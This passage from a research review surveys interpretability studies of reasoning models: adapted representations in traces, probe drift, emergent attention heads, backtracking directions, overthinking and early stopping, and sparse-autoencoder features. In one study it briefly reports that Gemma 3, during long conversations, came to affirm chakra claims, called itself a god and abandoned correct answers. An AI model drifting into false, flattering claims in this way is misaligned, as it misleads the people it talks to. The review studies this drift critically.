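Early in the traces, the centred vectors for the same action in different namings had little in common. They grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens, when the model typically went from examining single actions to building sequences of them. By layer 40, the vectors clustered by action rather than by word. As the model worked on the ordinary puzzles, its vectors for the normal action names also moved towards the cross-naming vectors from the mystery puzzles.

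Vectors for different actions also became less similar, which the researchers interpret as the model actively distinguishing between the actions. Centring alone could produce much of this effect. Centred vectors sum to zero, so a vector that becomes more similar to one of them must, on average, become less similar to the others.

Convergence does not make a model good at the puzzles. The researchers found the same pattern in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which solved only 8% of them.

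QwQ's base model also adapts its representations when it reads QwQ's traces. Its vectors converge in much the same way, only slightly more slowly, so the ability to adapt a word's representation seems to come from ordinary pretraining. QwQ's contribution is to write the thousands of relevant tokens over which the adaptation takes place. It is still unclear whether the base model could use its adapted vectors to solve a puzzle, because it broke down in such long contexts when the researchers tried steering it.

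### Moving late vectors to an early point in the trace

If the adapted vectors help, supplying them early should raise accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues collected vectors at 7,000 tokens from 40 solved puzzles. On 100 other puzzles, they changed the residual stream wherever an action or condition was named between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. With h for the original state and v for the late vector:

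new state = ⅔h + ⅓v, rescaled to the length of h

The model then continued normally. With the first set of names, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, or to 44% with cross-naming vectors. These are the results at the best of four layers, and a gain of ten puzzles in 100 could partly be chance. The averages over 14 namings are much smaller:

| Layer | Gain with the naming's own vectors, in points | p-value | Gain with cross-naming vectors, in points | p-value |
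|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

Three of the eight gains are significant at the 5% level, but none would remain so after a standard correction for eight comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. All eight gains are positive, though, and random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

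In control tests, even random vectors improved accuracy in the first ten layers, perhaps because they disrupted the words' misleading meanings. The researchers also shuffled the vectors, so that "attack" might receive the vector for "stack". Shuffled vectors lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry the actions' meanings. But from layer 30 on, they helped about as much as the correct vectors, so gains in late layers are poor evidence that the model used those meanings. The shuffled tests covered fewer layers and namings than the main tests.

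Two further experiments changed the states between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. In one, the researchers replaced the states at action and condition names with vectors built from the cross-naming averages. Correctly matched vectors gave higher accuracy than shuffled ones. But the model still did reasonably well when every action received the same vector, so much of the information it needed must have been available from other tokens or later text. In the other experiment, subtracting the adapted vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones, with a standard error of about one point. The experiments support a small causal role for the adapted vectors, but they don't show that adaptation accounts for most of QwQ's advantage over ordinary models.

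### The text of the trace and the computation behind it

A longer trace gives a model more text to read and also more computation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, separated the two. They trained probes to predict a problem's correct answer from the final-layer state at the last token, taken before the model had written anything and then at several points in its response. They compared seven models in the Qwen2.5-7B family, ranging from the base model to versions trained to reason.

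The next table covers the true-or-false versions of four tasks, where guessing is right 50% of the time. The last two columns show the largest improvement, in percentage points, by any later model over the base model.

| Task | Base model's probe accuracy before writing | Gain in probe accuracy | Gain in written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard logic-grid puzzles | 60% | 2 | 30 |
| hard multi-step deductions | 92% | 4 | 20 |
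| competition mathematics | 65% | 11 | 49 |
| spotting false statements | 60% | 2 | 11 |

Further training therefore did little to improve what a model can work out on first reading a problem. Some of the gain in written answers may reflect better answering habits, since written accuracy rose by 32 points on a multiple-choice version of the last task that needs little reasoning.

During the response, probe accuracy rose on the logic puzzles and mathematics and stayed level on the factual task. It fell on deductions the models could already solve at first reading, and it fell most in the strong reasoning models. The researchers cut off the responses at 5,120 tokens, so these results cover only the beginning of a long trace.

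To find the cause of the rise, Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, different texts after the problem. Real traces about the same problem helped, but rows of dots, repetitions of the prompt and a trace about another problem did not. With a trace from R1-Distill, Qwen's probe accuracy was closer to R1-Distill's than to the accuracy Qwen reached with its own trace. Traces from the full DeepSeek-R1 also improved Qwen's representations. The researchers conclude that the rise comes mainly from the meaning of the text, and much less from extra computation or differences between the models.

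This agrees with the finding that QwQ's base model adapts to QwQ's traces. It does not rule out useful computation over meaningless tokens in general, because these models were not trained to use such tokens, whereas Pfau and colleagues trained theirs to use rows of dots. Probe accuracy could also rise for the simpler reason that the trace has ruled out three options or already stated the answer, which makes the answer easy to read from the states of any model that understands the text. The result would be stronger evidence of adaptation if the researchers had removed such statements.

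### Traces as paths

Both studies compare states at separate points in a trace. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, instead treat the whole sequence as a path. They average the final-layer states over each reasoning step, with all earlier steps in the context, and obtain one point yₜ per step. They then compare paths in three ways:

- Position is the point yₜ itself.
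- Velocity is the change from one step to the next, yₜ − yₜ₋₁.
- Curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive points.

The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on a circle of radius 0.71, so the curvature there is 1.41. If the points were on a straight line, the curvature would be zero.

The researchers had GPT-5 write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The table shows how similar the paths of two texts were in Qwen3-4B when the texts shared only their logical argument, topic or language. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

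| Shared feature | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| logical structure | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| topic | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| language | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Position mostly reflects the language of an argument, while the turns in the path reflect its logic. Five other models gave similar results. In the smallest Qwen3 model, shuffling the steps of each argument reduced the similarities in velocity and curvature to 0.04 or less but hardly changed those in position.

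Zhou and colleagues see this as evidence that models have internalised logic beyond the surface of the text, but similarities in the text itself could also explain it. Versions of the same argument come from one template, so their matching steps probably have similar lengths and similar connecting words, such as "if" and "therefore". These similarities could bend the paths in the same places, and shuffling the steps would remove that effect too. The study also can't link the shape of a path to whether a model reasons correctly, because the models only read the arguments.

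### Probes that fail as the context changes

If a word's vector changes over a trace, a probe fitted at one point may give wrong readings at another. Two 2026 studies tested this in conversations.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions on general facts, each with a right and a wrong answer, and trained a probe to separate the two from the state at the answer. They then replayed conversations that the model had not written and measured

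margin = Σ (probe's score for the right answer − its score for the wrong answer)

A negative margin means that the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. An instruction to answer everything with the opposite, followed by two examples, was enough to reverse the margin. Such prompts were therefore added to the training data to find a direction that did not depend on how the model was told to behave.

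The improved direction still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. On general questions, the margin stayed positive. On questions about the subject of the conversation, it became negative. The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
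|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99% | 95% in both |
| consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| chakras | 78% | 0% |

The direction still separated true from false for general facts, but particular claims had moved along it. One explanation is that the direction tracks what the model treats as true in its current role. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the readings alternated with each speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so studies of small models may understate the problem.

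Steering can go wrong in the same way. A vector that pushed the model towards "yes" on questions about chakras pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, though its effect on the consciousness questions stayed the same. The study covers few conversations. Its main readings are of the model's state after an answer is already in the text, so they do not show that the direction influences what the model says.

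Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (*Knowing When Not to Answer*, October 2026) tested probes that detect whether a question contains enough information to answer. They trained the probes on single questions and applied them to 423 conversations in which each user message revealed one more condition of a task. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks an incomplete case above a complete one, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score was 0.94 to 0.98 on single questions. On conversations, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested, so some probes ranked complete cases above incomplete ones more often than not. The probes usually classified the information as complete one or two turns too early.

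New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, and their directions were 57 to 81 degrees away from those of the probes for single questions. But a classifier that only counted the words in the user's messages did just as well, so the new probes may not be detecting the model's judgement at all. The conversations averaged only about four turns, so a change in the form of the input can make a probe fail long before length becomes a problem.

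The relevant information may also be at different tokens at different points in a reasoning trace. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that ordinary linear probes, which read a single token, predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS barely better than chance across the trace. Attention probes, which combine information from many positions using learned weights, succeeded. Some apparent drift may therefore come from reading the wrong token.

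How a probe combines information across positions also affects how well it works on long contexts. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), training an attention probe on contexts of up to a million tokens gave a test error of 2.38% but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A redesigned probe trained only on short contexts reached 2.53%. Some signals therefore remain readable in contexts much longer than those used in training. Researchers could test which signals remain readable across a reasoning trace by fitting the same probe at 1,000, 5,000 and 15,000 tokens and testing each version at the other two points, using problems whose correct labels stay fixed throughout.

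## What reasoning training changes, and what makes a trace continue or stop

QwQ's base model adapts its representations to a trace almost as well as QwQ does, so reasoning training must add something else. The two main proposals are that training builds new components for reasoning, or that it teaches the base model when to use components it already has.

### Attention heads that appear during training

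To study how reasoning training changes circuits, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits in Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with those in R1-Distill models of the same sizes, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces. They also trained the smaller Qwen model themselves, using supervised fine-tuning in one run and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, in others, and extracted a circuit every 100 steps.

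Their method approximates activation patching. The model reads the same problem twice, once followed by the opening words it would normally write, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and once followed by the opening words of the model it is being compared with. For a connection from component u to a later component v:

score(u → v) = (u's output in the first run − u's output in the second) · gradient at v

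The gradient, averaged over steps between the two runs, measures how strongly v's input affects the prediction. The researchers kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, then pruned the weak ones. They called a head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

Distillation kept about two thirds of the attention heads in the original circuit and added many new ones. Supervised fine-tuning had a similar effect, with about half of the new heads appearing in the first 100 steps and most of them lasting to the end of training. GRPO added fewer heads. Their number rose and fell with the reward, and only a few remained. Llama-3.2-1B fit this pattern less well because GRPO added many heads after step 500.

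The ablation results are mixed. The table shows the R1-Distill models' accuracy, in percent, after the researchers zeroed 5 to 10 heads of each kind.

| Zeroed heads | 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.6 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| emergent | 16.6 | 59.0 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| found only in the original model's circuit | 23.3 | 53.0 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| from a circuit for trivia questions | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

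Removing the emergent heads lowered the smaller model's AIME score, but on AMC, removing the older heads did more damage than removing the emergent ones. Removing the trivia heads destroyed the model's performance. The larger model did slightly better on AIME without its emergent heads, but each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is a single problem. Replacing either emergent or older heads with their average output, instead of zero, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

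These results don't establish that the emergent heads do the reasoning. The two prompts differ in how a response opens, so the circuits may partly consist of heads that control writing style. Qwen3-8B had no heads that were active only when its reasoning mode was on.

### Reasoning steps that a base model can already carry out

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the other account by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. Their method has three steps:

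1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences of the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, according to the model's internal states. Typical categories would be checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, the researchers train a steering vector that makes the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's.
3. Both models then read the same growing text. Where they agree on the next token, the system writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's states select a category, and the base model writes the token with that category's vector added.

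They measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage this hybrid recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The next table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The ORZ models learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | reinforcement | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
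| ORZ-7B | reinforcement | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | reinforcement | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three benchmarks, recovery averaged 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches its results only if QwQ is counted as distilled. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%.

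The hybrid's performance depends on which vectors it uses. For two ORZ models, the hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the benchmarks, but only 20% to 28% when it picked categories at random. With random vectors, it did worse than the base model. Steering affected only 5% to 12% of tokens in the ORZ hybrids, so the base model wrote most of the solution without steering.

This is good evidence that base models can carry out many reasoning steps when something else determines which step to take. But the 76% average depends heavily on small models and easy problems. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter ORZ models, recovery on the two sets of competition problems was only 49% to 60%, leaving much of the gain there unexplained. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may be low for distilled models either because distillation taught new mechanisms or because training failed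 to find the right steering vectors.

Experiments with very small updates point the same way. Venhoff and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues' finding that rank-1 adapters, which change each weight matrix only by the product of two vectors, recover 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors that guide base models to reason, and found that the gains from reinforcement learning were spread across the whole network instead of a few layers. A small update may still produce behaviour the base model never had, so these results are stronger evidence about the size of the change than about its kind.

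### A direction that triggers backtracking

Backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, is a useful test case because base models rarely do it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for its origin in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They collected traces for 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked. Both the reasoning model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then read these traces. For each model, the researchers computed

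vector = average state shortly before backtracking − average state overall

The vector comes from layer 10 states 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking begins, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. It can therefore capture what leads to backtracking and not just the word "Wait".

The base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction. Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, to a similar degree. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. The base model's vector did not directly raise the probability of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract, which the reasoning model has learned to respond to by backtracking.

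The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was not. Random noise also increased the number of "Wait"s, though by much less. Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model.

### How far the two accounts conflict

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A head that emerges in Park's sense already existed in the base model, and training increased its influence enough for it to join the circuit. The backtracking result shows how this could happen, because the base model already has the direction and training adds a response to it. Receiver heads also exist in base models.

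Both studies find that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. This is plausible, because only imitation trains a model on another model's text. However, neither study fully isolates the effect of the training method. Park and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times higher for supervised training than in their main GRPO run, though they also tried GRPO at a higher rate. In Venhoff's study, the performance gap between the base and reasoning models was usually larger for the distilled models, which left more to gain.

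Behavioural evidence is also divided. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with reinforcement-trained ones if both get enough attempts at each problem. This suggests that training mainly makes existing solutions more likely. However, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement-trained models produced solutions that the base model never did. Later experiments on artificial tasks may explain the difference, because in them reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only if supervised training had first taught it the basic skills.

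### The number of layers used for each token

Reasoning training could also make each pass through the network do more. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared four R1-Distill models with their base models on this point. They looked for the layer at which a model stops working out its prediction and starts refining it, and called this its effective depth. They located it in three ways:

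- They compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream. A negative similarity means that the layer removes information and a positive one that it strengthens what is already there. Effective depth is where the average turns positive.
- They converted the state after each layer into a prediction, as if it were the last layer, and found where its distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
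- They found the layer at which the five likeliest tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3.

The table gives the layer for the base model, then for the reasoning model, on problems from the 2024 AIME.

| Parameters | Layers in total | Similarity | Distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16, 17 | 23, 24 | 23, 24 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 16, 16 | 24, 24 | 24, 24 |
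| 14 billion | 48 | 30, 30 | 42, 41 | 45, 44 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46, 46 | 59, 57 | 60, 58 |

Effective depth hardly differs between the base and reasoning models. It also changes little between easy and hard tasks, so the models don't seem to use more layers for harder ones. In their survey, Hu and colleagues base their conclusion about longer contexts partly on this result.

The measures are crude, as the paper acknowledges. For the 14-billion-parameter model, they disagree by up to 15 layers. On school mathematics, the distance measure put the effective depth of the smallest reasoning model at layer 1, compared with layer 22 for its base model. The measures show where a prediction settles, so they could miss a change in what the earlier layers compute. All four reasoning models were distilled rather than trained by reinforcement learning.

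Behavioural evidence also suggests that written reasoning makes up for limited depth. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted mathematics problems by their number of equations, a rough measure of how many sequential steps they need. Without written reasoning, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more. With written reasoning, it fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. Writing must also help in other ways, since it nearly doubled accuracy even on problems with one equation.

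Reasoning models may differ from their baselines in more than context length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) compared the paths that internal states follow over a response, after correcting for length. Reasoning models took more direct paths on harder programming problems (median correlation of 0.41), while their baselines showed no such trend (−0.04). The difference was much weaker in mathematics. These findings are compatible with the result on depth, because the paths run across tokens, not layers.

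### How much of a trace the model needs

If reasoning models gain mainly by writing more, they need to know when to stop. Overthinking is the common name for reasoning that continues without benefit or even does harm. To measure it, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, split correct traces into steps and made the model answer after the first step, the first two steps, and so on. If a trace has N steps and the model first answers correctly after step k:

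redundancy = 1 − k/N

If a model could answer after the fourth step of a 20-step trace, the trace has a redundancy of 80%. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across four models and two sets of mathematics problems, and was still 46% to 85% on the hardest level of MATH-500.

These figures probably overstate the waste. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the model could typically answer after a single step, so it may have needed no reasoning on many of these problems. The measure also counts the first correct answer even if the model would have given a wrong one a step later, and it doesn't account for the value of checking.

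Zhai and colleagues blame the reward used in training. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, another thousand tokens cost nothing, and a model should take them for even the smallest gain in accuracy. They prove that under such a reward no finite expected length is optimal. That can only hold if further reasoning keeps improving the expected result, since otherwise the model should stop at the peak. Their remedy is a penalty for length:

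reward = correctness − λ × number of tokens

With a per-token penalty of λ = 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point.

### Internal signals that an answer is right

If a model's internal states encode whether its current answer is correct, the model could use that information to stop reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the states contain this information. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece ended with an intermediate answer, and had another model mark each answer as right or wrong. They then trained a small probe to predict these marks from the final-layer state at the end of each piece, and in many cases a linear probe was enough.

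On mathematics problems with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points, so about 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be right were right. The probe transferred well to easier mathematics problems (83%) but poorly to logic puzzles (63%).

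A probe can detect signs of whether an intermediate answer will be right before the model states it. A tenth of the way through a piece of the trace, a probe predicted this with about 65% accuracy, compared with 79% at best. But about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always guessing "right" would have done almost as well as the best probe. The ranking score is therefore better evidence than accuracy. Part of the early signal may also reflect the problem's difficulty, since a probe that recognises easy problems can predict many right answers without assessing the answers themselves.

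A probe on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse, which suggests that reasoning training strengthens the signal. But the two models' texts also differ. Reasoning traces often contain explicit checks, which could make correctness easier to read from the states.

### Stopping early

The model does not make full use of this signal. When Zhang and colleagues ended the trace as soon as the probe was at least 85% confident in an answer, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold cut tokens by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was up to five points less accurate than using the probe, for a similar number of tokens.

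Results from 2026 are less consistent. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when a model has settled on its answer. On MATH-500, stopping at that point saved 39% of the tokens but kept 89% of the full accuracy. On logic-grid puzzles, the same probe saved 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports saving about 500 tokens per question in Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy loss of under 2%. In that paper, a probe trained for no particular task did about as well as task-specific probes.

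Another approach is to interrupt the model regularly, ask for its answer, and stop once the answer no longer changes. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stable answer is not a safe signal to stop, and it also counts the tokens used in asking. Suppose a full trace takes 4,000 tokens and the rule stops it at 2,400, an apparent saving of 40%. If the system asks every 64 tokens and each reply takes 32, the 37 replies add 1,184 tokens, so the real saving is about 10%. Probes on internal states avoid these extra tokens because they don't make the model write anything.

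Steering can also shorten traces. The survey by Hu and colleagues cites studies that found separate directions for carrying out a step, reflecting on it and switching to another approach. Steering a model towards carrying out steps suppressed excessive deliberation.

### What a model gains by continuing

Whether to stop depends on two probabilities, as Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out. One is the chance π that the model's current answer is right. The other is the chance Φ that its final answer will be right if it continues:

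gain in accuracy from stopping = π − Φ

To determine whether a model should keep reasoning, a probe must estimate both the chance that the current answer is right and the chance that the final answer would be. When the current answer has a 60% chance of being right, for example, the model should continue if the final answer has an 80% chance and stop if it has a 40% chance.

Zhou, Rong and Lin interrupted R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B every 512 tokens. They ran four continuations from each of 379 points where the model's current answer was right. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

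Continuing can also help the model recover from an inserted error. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence that called the right answer a mistake and gave a wrong one instead. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it continued, almost the same as without the inserted sentence (94.4%).

They then applied different stopping rules to recorded traces. The perfect rule in the table uses the right answer to stop each trace at the best point.

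| Stopping rule | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| perfect | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| stop when answers agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |
| stop when a trained model predicts harm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |

Even perfect stopping would raise accuracy by only about two points, although it would save 39% of the tokens. None of the practical rules tested raised accuracy while saving tokens. For models like these, early stopping is mainly useful for saving computation.

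*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) puts more emphasis on the harm of continued reasoning, because models often reach the correct answer and then reason away from it. Its ideal stopping rule ends the trace at the first point where the model would answer correctly. This rule also benefits from lucky guesses, because it checks the model's answer at many points and needs only one to be correct.

### The inverted U and the effect of difficulty

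Many studies find that accuracy first rises with the length of a trace and then falls. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports this inverted U for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds a length at which accuracy peaks across various tasks and models. Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and its 7-billion-parameter distilled version, but a nearly flat curve for a Qwen3 reasoning model.

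*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) suggests that wrongly answered questions have longer traces because harder problems produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Accuracy among the traces still running can also fall without any answer getting worse. If three of four running traces have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces drops from 75% to 50%.

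Zhou, Rong and Lin separated the two effects. The table shows how accuracy among unfinished traces changed between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

| Model | Total change | Change in the answers | Change in which traces remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
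| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every model, the traces still running improved. Where the curve fell, it was because the traces with right answers had finished. This strongly supports the objection, at least in small models and fairly short traces. In a run of up to 16,384 tokens, the answers also seemed to improve, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a decline.

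The pattern also appears among different attempts at the same problem, so difficulty can't fully explain it. The curves for Qwen3 and gpt-oss in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* compare each trace with others for the same problem. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several attempts at a question was up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mainly for questions a model solves only some of the time, and that accuracy on these is highest near the average length of the correct attempts. This peak follows partly from the method, which measures length relative to the correct attempts, and these cluster around their own average by definition.

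Even for a single problem, a link between length and errors need not mean that length causes the errors. A model that takes a wrong turn will often write more and also fail more often. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* that, across ten reasoning models, the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors better than length did. Accuracy also improved significantly when they removed the abandoned parts from traces and let the models continue. Failed attempts therefore seem to mislead later reasoning, perhaps because later tokens can still attend to them.

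## How well interpretability methods work on long traces

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 4,208 tokens. The model that generated them has 48 layers of 40 heads, so an average trace involves about 17 billion query-key pairs across all heads. A 128,000-token context would involve about 16 trillion. Even storing the attention weights is hard. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one head's weights need 20 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. For the 272 heads of Gemma 3 4B, that comes to 5.4 terabytes (the paper gives 3.84, which doesn't match its own figures).

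A second difficulty is that each token in a trace becomes input for every later prediction, while most methods explain how a model predicts one token from a fixed text. Suppose an internal state early in a trace affects the answer 2,000 tokens later. Later attention heads may have read information from that state directly, or the state may only have changed which words the model wrote next. Patching the state while keeping the text fixed misses the second route, as does blocking attention to a sentence. If the model continues writing after the patch, the new text soon differs from the original, and the two can no longer be compared token by token.

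### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. With h for the state and f for the features' activations:

f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)
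ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction ĥ, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most.

A sparse autoencoder describes what a state contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same form, but it reads a feed-forward block's input and learns to reproduce its output, so it can replace the block. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with transcoders and drew attribution graphs of the resulting model. A graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and each edge shows how much one node contributed to another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes these graphs as a partial account of a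 model's steps. Each graph explains a single prediction, so covering every token of an average trace in *Thought Anchors* would take 4,208 graphs.

*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) was an early and very small application to written reasoning. It tested two Pythia models on school mathematics problems, with inputs of at most 256 tokens. Some prompts included three worked solutions and others only the problem. Moving features from runs with worked solutions into runs without them made the right answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter model. The features came from the last token of the input, before the model had written any reasoning, so they may reflect the worked solutions rather than a reasoning process.

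### Features that follow wording

Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by finding those that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to more than words. They used six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and took the 100 most promising features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The test has two stages:

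1. They insert a few of the words that most activate a feature into ordinary web text. If the feature becomes more active, the words alone can trigger it.
2. If the feature does not respond, Gemini 3 Pro writes text without reasoning that is meant to activate it, and paraphrases of real reasoning that are meant to silence it.

In the first stage, 45% to 90% of features responded at least weakly to the inserted words, counting each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting them. In the Gemma 3 and R1-Distill models, 23% to 66% of features had a large response. Ma and colleagues put 248 of the remaining features through the second stage, and none passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

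A simplified calculation shows why sparse autoencoders might favour wording over the rest of the reasoning. In the paper's model, the sparsity penalty shrinks every component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. When λ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. If the word "wait" adds a component of size 1 in one direction, 0.8 remains. If the rest of the reasoning also has norm 1 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, each component is 0.1, so the penalty removes them all.

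The experiments are strong evidence that a feature's greater activity on reasoning text is not enough to identify it as a reasoning feature. They are weaker evidence that autoencoders miss reasoning altogether, because the criteria require a single feature to track reasoning in general, however the text is worded, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features. They also cut all texts into 64-token pieces, so the experiments were unlikely to detect a feature that tracks an unfinished subgoal over thousands of tokens.

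The steering results provide little evidence either way. The paper describes the effects as minimal, but steering with one feature lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering probably disrupted the model's output in general.

### Comparing a reasoning model with its base model

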